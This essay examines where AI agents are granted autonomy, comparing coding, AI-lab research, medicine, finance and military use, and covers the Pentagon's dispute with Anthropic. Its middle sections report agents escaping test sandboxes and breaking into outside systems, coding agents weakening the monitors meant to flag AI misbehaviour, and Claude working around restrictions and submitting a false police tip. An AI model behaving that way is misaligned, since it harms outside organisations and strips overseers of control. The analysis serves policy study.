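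The median turn by Anthropic's agents lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn, and then fell back somewhat. The increase was gradual and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company infers that people could already have given its agents more freedom than they did. Growing trust or more ambitious projects would explain a gradual increase better than growing ability.

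Less reassuringly, people supervise agents less on the complex tasks that are hardest to check, because few want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. They were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for the most complex. Agents make up for some of this by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

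Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to notice trouble and step in, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic would benefit from this policy, because customers get less out of an agent that keeps waiting for permission. But a tired person who clicks "approve" 300 times a day is probably a poor safeguard, as the pressure on people who approve military targets also suggests.

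### Why software came first

A coding agent usually works on a copy of the program. Automated tests then check the new version, and the programmer reviews the changed lines and can return to the old version if they are bad. The change can't hurt customers until the programmer releases it. The tests and the saved copy limit harm in roughly the way that the fence and the empty cab do in a mine.

Cheap checking matters as much as safety, because it makes an unreliable agent worth using. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and checking always catches the failure, then:

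expected time saved = chance of success × time the task would take a person − time needed to check

If an agent succeeds half the time at a three-hour task, a programmer who needs ten minutes to check its work saves 80 minutes on average. A lawyer using an equally reliable agent on a task of the same length loses 30 minutes on average if checking takes two hours because every cited case has to be read. Anthropic's researchers also say that in law, medicine and finance, verifying an agent's work may take so much effort that trust grows slowly.

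Within software, agents also seem to get less freedom when their mistakes can affect outsiders. In the table, agents that check whether systems are running have far more autonomy than agents that put fixes into live applications, where a bad fix reaches users immediately.

Other explanations also fit. Software engineers built the agents, and built them for their own work first. Agents may also simply be better at code. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organisation METR, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, relying mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. METR found similar rates of improvement in other fields but different levels of ability. The effects of ability and easy checking are hard to separate, because developers can also train models more easily on problems that a computer can mark.

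### The AI companies as a setting of their own

The companies that build AI agents use them earlier and more heavily than almost anyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company relies on coding agents for its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

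From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded without help in 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but in only 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models for users. A company that works this way accepts many failed attempts because each one wastes only some computing and a little of somebody's time. Armies accept lost drones for a similar reason.

OpenAI's researchers have strong reasons to put up with that. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Given a hypothetical choice in a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents.

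AI agents can be given more freedom without failing more often. Anthropic staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Staff supervised the agent less because it had improved, so they did not have to tolerate more harm.

The incidents of 2026 tested the companies' tolerance for harm more severely. On July 20 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service it used for training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that trial-and-error training of the newest models meant for release stopped for two weeks, while some other work resumed sooner under tighter security. In October the company disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant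 to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes. Unlike a haul truck, which cannot edit the traffic-control system that keeps it away from other vehicles, a coding agent can sometimes reach the code that monitors it.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both companies as slowing releases and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping". This fairly summarizes the tolerance for harm their actions show. The pauses delayed their work and no regulator had ordered them, but they were short compared with California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving, which has no end date and followed errors that hurt nobody.

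A mine owner also decides when to restart after an accident, but everyone inside the mine works under safety law and has at least some training. The owners of websites and servers that an escaped agent reaches never agreed to the risk. A company's tolerance for harm also depends on its rivals. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a pause so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of rival companies have backed the idea. Company leaders who publicly call the pace too fast but carry on are presumably worried about what their competitors will do. Rivalry had the same effect on the two armies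 in Ukraine.

### How agents got out of closed sites

Developers test agents in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should keep them away from other systems. In the summer of 2026, several sandboxes failed. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic found that Claude had reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Google model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing credentials it had treated as part of the exercise.

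These tests were unusual. Axios notes that Anthropic had deliberately switched off its models' normal safeguards against hacking, and that in one case an outside company had mistakenly left the test environment open to the internet. Uber had similarly disabled its car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests before the death in Tempe. Removing a safeguard for a test makes sense only if the test stays contained.

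Anthropic also tested whether its model had attacked only because it took the target for a simulation. Researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although its output acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and stresses that the models kept to the exercise they had been given and did not try to hide what they did. Even so, a developer can't rely on an agent to notice when it has gone outside the test environment.

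A haul truck cannot look for a gap in a mine's fence, but an AI agent may treat a restriction as one more problem to solve in finishing its task. The formula for expected harm assumes that failure and exposure are independent, but when an agent breaks out, the failure itself exposes people. The developer therefore cannot claim a low risk by multiplying a small chance of misbehaviour by a small chance that someone is in reach.

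Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes fixes to how the company contains its models during tests. A program now watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated searches of recent tests found no case of Claude breaking through the company's own sandbox to outside systems. They did find several cases where staff had set up the sandbox wrongly and models had used the mistake, though without compromising anything outside, so agents can evidently find faults that the sandbox's builders missed.

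### The false tip and other unintended actions

In October Anthropic reported a milder but broader set of problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a paywall or access controls, or avoided limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the summer's break-ins, but it did not name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily check the assessment.

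On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and Claude used the site's form to suggest that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found that the site had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them.

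Someone else's spam filter prevented any harm. If a detective had followed up the tip, the police could have deleted it afterwards, but they could not have recovered the time spent on it or restored the hopes of the victim's family. Anthropic had sent the model to random pages on the public internet, so the model did not break out of anything to get there. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, choose mapped streets for their cars.

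Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful, because programmers want it to try another way when the first one fails. But a good agent has to distinguish a broken tool from a deliberate restriction. In the study of Claude Code, the agent stopped fairly often to ask questions, but sensible questions in coding sessions are little evidence of how an agent will behave on a stranger's website.

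Anthropic has since changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This keeps the tests off real websites entirely, but an agent that will later fill in forms for customers now has to be tested on imitation websites, and some of its mistakes will appear only when it uses real ones.

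### Europe's research exemption

The European Union has some of the strongest powers over the companies that build these agents, but it isn't clear that those powers cover tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and limit the dangers, but exempts research. The European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and the office had found them insufficient. The office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

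Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission is still studying the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them, because both incidents happened during testing.

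California's workplace regulator drew a similar boundary when it decided that a field without employees is not a workplace. That decision is reasonable as long as the driverless tractor stays in the field. Likewise, an exemption for research is reasonable as long as tests stay in the laboratory, and a test that reaches another company's servers has, for that company's purposes, left it.

Lawyers for an AI developer could reply that lawmakers exempted the activity regardless of the outcome, and that laws on hacking and damages still apply. They could add that researchers would have little idea of their duties in advance if an exemption disappeared whenever a test went wrong. That objection is serious for a university laboratory but weaker for a company that tests hacking skills with the safeguards off, since the company can foresee the consequences of an escape and plan for them.

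EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards. The case does not depend on what European lawmakers meant by "research".

### Fields where a mistake hurts somebody else

When a coding agent fails, it usually harms the person who chose to use it. In medicine and law, an agent's failures harm patients and clients. They did not choose the agent and may never learn that one was involved, so their risk is closer to a pedestrian's than to a miner's.

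The scores in Anthropic's sample fit this. Agents that fetched patients' records had an autonomy score of 3.2, less than half that of agents that checked on computer systems. Tolerance for harm doesn't fully explain the difference. Fetching a record on request is a small task that leaves little to decide, and strict privacy rules govern who may see the result. The scores also describe groups of calls from early 2026 and are too coarse to show how much freedom hospitals or law firms give agents now.

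Finance is more revealing because it includes both risks that people accept and risks that others impose on them. Agents that traded cryptocurrency had one of the highest autonomy scores, 7.7, although a bad trade is usually impossible to reverse and takes place in an open market with strangers. If the trades were real, the agents probably had this freedom because the traders were willing to lose money, at least when it was their own. A bank that let an agent move its customers' savings would impose the same risk on people who had not agreed to it. For agents as for machines, who bears the loss may matter more than broad categories such as finance or farming.

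Mistakes in these fields also take longer to show. A failed software test appears in seconds, but a missed diagnosis may be discovered only after months, and a badly drafted contract only when the parties disagree. By then, the person who relied on the agent may have given it hundreds more cases. A human reviewer can shorten the delay, but only by redoing much of the work, which removes the saving.

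### Which view the pattern fits

AI agents first acted without approval in coding and routine monitoring, where most mistakes waste a few minutes. This goes against the simple form of the proving-ground view, under which agents would first have done so where people accept serious harm.

The AI companies' own use of agents is the best case for the proving-ground view. They gave agents unusual freedom, the agents caused real trouble for outsiders, and the companies used what they learned to build better monitors and barriers. But it is hard to see how accepting the break-ins made the agents mature any faster. A sealed sandbox would have taught the companies most of the same lessons, and OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its newest models because of the failures. As with the death in Tempe, harm to an outsider held back the company that caused it. Still, tests on the open internet have some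 value because an imitation website is never quite like a real one. A defender of the proving-ground view could therefore argue that some lessons can't be learned without some risk to outsiders.

The closed-site view does better, since it predicts that agents will get freedom early where an operator can isolate them and undo their mistakes. It needs amending for software, though. Unlike a mine, which is closed off by its land, a software environment stays closed only as long as its barrier holds the agent, and more capable agents are better at getting out.

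Coding fits both the closed-site view and the civilian-market view, but customer service and sales help a little in choosing between them. Companies spend heavily on both, and an agent's mistakes there reach customers at once. Each made up only a few per cent of the sample, which suggests that a large market is not enough for agents to be given much freedom. This evidence is weak because such jobs need few tool calls, so the count understates them. Demand clearly matters inside the AI companies, where researchers are using thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day.

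### What instant copying changes

Seventeen years after the first commercial driverless haul trucks, the world had fewer than 4,000 of them, because companies had to build each truck and survey each mine. A software company can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. The same Claude models already write code for one customer and answer complaints for another. A hospital or bank could connect them to its systems within days if its lawyers and security staff allowed it.

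Copies of an agent also gather evidence quickly. Showing that an agent does something harmful less than once in 100,000 actions takes about 300,000 actions without a failure. A thousand copies that each act once a minute would get there in five hours, whereas a thousand tractors would need decades to show that they are as safe as ordinary farm work. This works only if every failure is visible. Automated tests give clear results on code within those five hours, but mistakes in legal advice may not appear until someone relies on it.

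An AI agent's skill does not transfer perfectly from one field to another, as METR's different levels of ability in different fields show, and evidence of its safety transfers much less well. A coding agent's good record consists largely of mistakes that a test caught or a programmer reversed. In a hospital, the same agent would be just as persistent when it met an obstacle, but it would have no test to run and its mistakes could harm a patient. The record of driverless mining trucks was equally poor evidence about driverless tractors working among fruit pickers, but that argument took years, and the tractors were kept away from the pickers in the meantime.

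Regulators no longer have years to write rules after the machines are in use. Western Australia wrote its mining code seven years after the first commercial trucks began operating, and could wait that long because there were so few of them. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers within weeks of the summer's break-ins, but had still not opened a formal investigation by early December. In the month that the office sent its questions, agents at OpenAI were completing twice the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that they had in March.

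Copies of an AI model also share its faults. A tired truck driver endangers one mine road, but a flaw in a widely used model appears wherever customers have installed it, including on programmers' laptops and in clinics. The developer can correct every copy at once, as Waymo can with its cars, but only after someone notices the flaw.

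## Whether armed forces will set the terms for AI agents

AI agents gained most of their freedom in coding, where a programmer can undo a bad change. Armed forces have reasons to give agents serious decisions early, even though a bad air strike can't be undone, and the American military says it would rather move fast than wait for better systems. Its influence on other users of agents depends partly on whether the companies that build agents can refuse its terms. One company tried to refuse them in 2026, and the case is still in court.

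### Why war might come first

The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, made urgency official policy in its January AI strategy. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and ordered a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Ukraine's army accepts unreliable drones because soldiers would die waiting for better ones. Hegseth wants the US military to take the same attitude, although its 2026 war with Iran was not a fight for the country's survival.

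Secrecy could also help agents gain power in war. The public knows that Waymos entered closed freeway lanes, but a military agent's mistakes on a classified network may stay hidden for decades. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, calls for a classified annex. But secrecy would make it harder for military habits to spread, because hospitals and banks can't cite a record they haven't seen.

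Armed forces have a lot of money too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion and lists drones among the priorities for extra funds. But the budget matters more for weapons than for general-purpose agents. Hegseth's strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI.

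Finally, an army may fear that its rivals won't wait. Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and the June order accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The order gives no evidence, though the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would be an example. Such fear can lead an army to loosen its rules even if its rivals are more careful than it thinks.

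The Pentagon is also responding to this urgency by creating a command for drones and robots, which should begin operating by October 1, 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate whatever authority is already available.

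### Speed against imperfect alignment

Hegseth's strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth estimates neither risk, and which is greater depends heavily on the agent's job.

Suppose an army could save ten soldiers' lives by deploying an agent a month earlier, but skipping that month of testing would leave in a fault that causes one extra error in every 1,000 decisions. If the agent makes 5,000 decisions that month, it makes five extra errors. The army should hurry if each error only sends a spare part to the wrong depot. But if the agent picks the wrong building and kills three people each time, hurrying would kill 15 people to save ten.

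The strategy's answer to this is that early use finds faults sooner. Hegseth wants AI in operators' hands, feedback "within days not years", and projects in which failure speeds up learning. This makes the proving-ground view government policy. As with drones, the approach works better for faults that operators can see than for strikes on the wrong people.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

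The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every strike, though people often assume it does. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

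The review may not have blocked many weapons either. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. The deputy secretary can waive most of it in cases of urgent military need. Legislative text catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out cyber operations, which other policies cover. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's power network by itself would therefore not need the review that a self-targeting drone needs, even if the attack cut power to a hospital.

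President Trump's June order gave the Department 90 days, until around September 3, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. As of December 5, 2026, the Department appears not to have published a revision, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy.

### Agents that plan and agents that choose targets

There is strong evidence that armed forces use general-purpose AI for planning, analysis and office work. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth's strategy offers leading AI models to the Department's three million staff through GenAI.mil. In September the Pentagon introduced rules for AI-assisted software development (Harper, *Pentagon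 sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). It is also trying AI for managing classified information (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026).

Code that an agent writes is as easy to test and undo in an army as in a company. Military plans are harder to check, because a bad one may look sensible until the fighting starts.

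There is much less evidence for agents that select targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that people made the final decisions. The drones in Ukraine that reportedly chose their own targets ran narrow image-recognition software, not a general-purpose agent. There appears to be no public case of an army letting a general-purpose agent select and strike people without human approval.

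Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven main projects, comes close to the boundary. It is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. An agent can support every step while an officer still approves each strike, so the phrase does not prove that the Pentagon plans to end that approval.

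But approval can become a formality if the agent proposes targets faster than people can check them. Suppose it proposes 600 a day and five officers check them in eight-hour shifts, which leaves four minutes for each target. If a proper check takes half an hour, the army needs 38 officers. With only five, the agent in effect chooses most of the targets, even though an officer approves every strike.

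CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring planning software under weapons rules when its output leads directly to a strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* more modestly calls for clearer definitions, because people routinely confuse autonomous weapons with "agentic warfare". The CSIS proposal covers more of the danger, but without a clear limit, weapons rules might also apply to routine logistics tools, such as a spreadsheet of fuel deliveries.

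### Ukraine, Russia and China

Public evidence from other armies is even patchier. Ukraine's best-documented AI is still the guidance software in its drones. Bondar found that Russia adapts open models such as Llama for military purposes, but this doesn't show that any of them picks targets.

In China, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army published work in 2024 on turning an early version of Llama into a military chatbot for intelligence and decision support. Publishing such work does not mean the system has been used in a war. All three countries have reason to hide what they use, so the lack of evidence of such use is weak reassurance.

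Open models weaken one possible restraint on armed forces. A supplier can write limits into a contract and cut off a customer who reaches its model over the internet, but it can't withdraw a model that an army has already downloaded.

### Testing and command responsibility

Armies have practical reasons to adopt AI agents slowly. An agent that misreads a map can kill the soldiers who trusted it, and commanders already distrust drones they can't recall. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that American commanders must use autonomous weapons with care and within the law of war. The June order keeps commanders accountable for their use of AI, which gives them a reason to refuse bad agents.

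This restraint is weaker than it sounds because the armed forces mostly judge themselves. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the order places accountability inside the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A general who judges a subordinate's use of an agent may be under orders to adopt agents quickly, whereas a mine inspector works for the state and isn't responsible for keeping the trucks running.

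The standards are also vague. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the American wording with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three leave commanders to decide what is appropriate, much as the law on harm to civilians does.

The speed of AI development makes testing harder. Hegseth wants the latest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If testers could grade 100 realistic targeting cases a day, they would have 3,000 results in that time. A perfect score would show only that the model's error rate was probably below one in 1,000, and the next model would need a new test. The 30-day target applies to AI models in general, so it would not by itself excuse a weapon from review, but it would put the same time pressure on testing any weapon built around such a model.

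Congress may add firmer rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require:

- human supervision of autonomous weapons, with a way to intervene or take manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
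- a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would give the Pentagon something like the incident records that have made Australian mines easier to judge. The bill would also require reports to Congress on weapons incidents and AI safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But it also urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, and the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Liang thought the Senate's rules had an uncertain future. Even if they pass, the office that would test the weapons might not have the staff to apply them properly, because the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting it by two-thirds.

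### The dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces depend on civilian companies for the most capable models, so those companies could restrain them by setting conditions. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which was incompatible with both bans.

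Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude presented a significant "supply chain risk", and three days later the Department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Other contractors could no longer use Anthropic as a subcontractor on the work the order covered.

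Amodei argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance threatened Americans' liberties. The Department said it did not want to do either, but would not let a supplier decide which lawful missions it could carry out. The dispute was therefore less about any planned weapon than about who should decide.

The Department's best argument is that a supplier that can update its model might quietly change what the model will do, and a soldier could discover this in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

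Anthropic's best argument is that the punishment was unnecessary, because a department that dislikes a contract can buy from another company without declaring the first one a security risk and barring other contractors from using it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage. The Department could answer that removing Claude suddenly would disrupt operations.

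### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its court brief.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Judge suspended the label on March 26 | Court refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Department, 2–1, September 25 |

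The judge in California, Rita Lin, held that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling the company a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The appeals court in Washington gave the Department much more latitude. When it declined to suspend the label in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Department considered authorised. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence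 work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

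### Whether a buyer can change a supplier's norms

The dispute is a good test of whether a permissive buyer can get a stricter supplier to loosen its terms. The Pentagon failed to make Anthropic drop its two remaining bans, and the company gave up the contracts. Anthropic had already moved some way towards what the military wanted on its other terms, though.

Other AI companies loosened their limits on military use before anyone threatened them. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon project that analysed drone video, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in 2024. Competition, patriotism and the size of the market probably all contributed, but outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered.

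OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to the company's published account, the agreement allows all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control. This limit depends on the Department's own policy, though its wording sounds close to Anthropic's ban. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, and the Department is due to rewrite it.

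The terms other suppliers accepted are less clear. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that the Department planned to put Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified and unclassified networks. The plan shows that the Department had alternatives to Claude, but not what xAI agreed to.

In the market for military AI, a single willing supplier can defeat a limit that every other company supports. If four companies each had an even chance of insisting on a limit, and decided independently, all four would insist only about 6% of the time. Similarly, a single objector in Geneva could block a treaty on autonomous weapons.

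The June order gives the government more power over its AI suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. The order also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle. It also means a developer that finds a dangerous flaw could fix its civilian customers' copies at once but would need permission to fix the army's.

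Neither the industry nor the military is united behind the Pentagon's position. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The Pentagon has so far influenced the terms on which companies sell to it, but there appears to be no public evidence that any AI company has relaxed its rules for hospitals, banks or police forces because of an agreement with an army.
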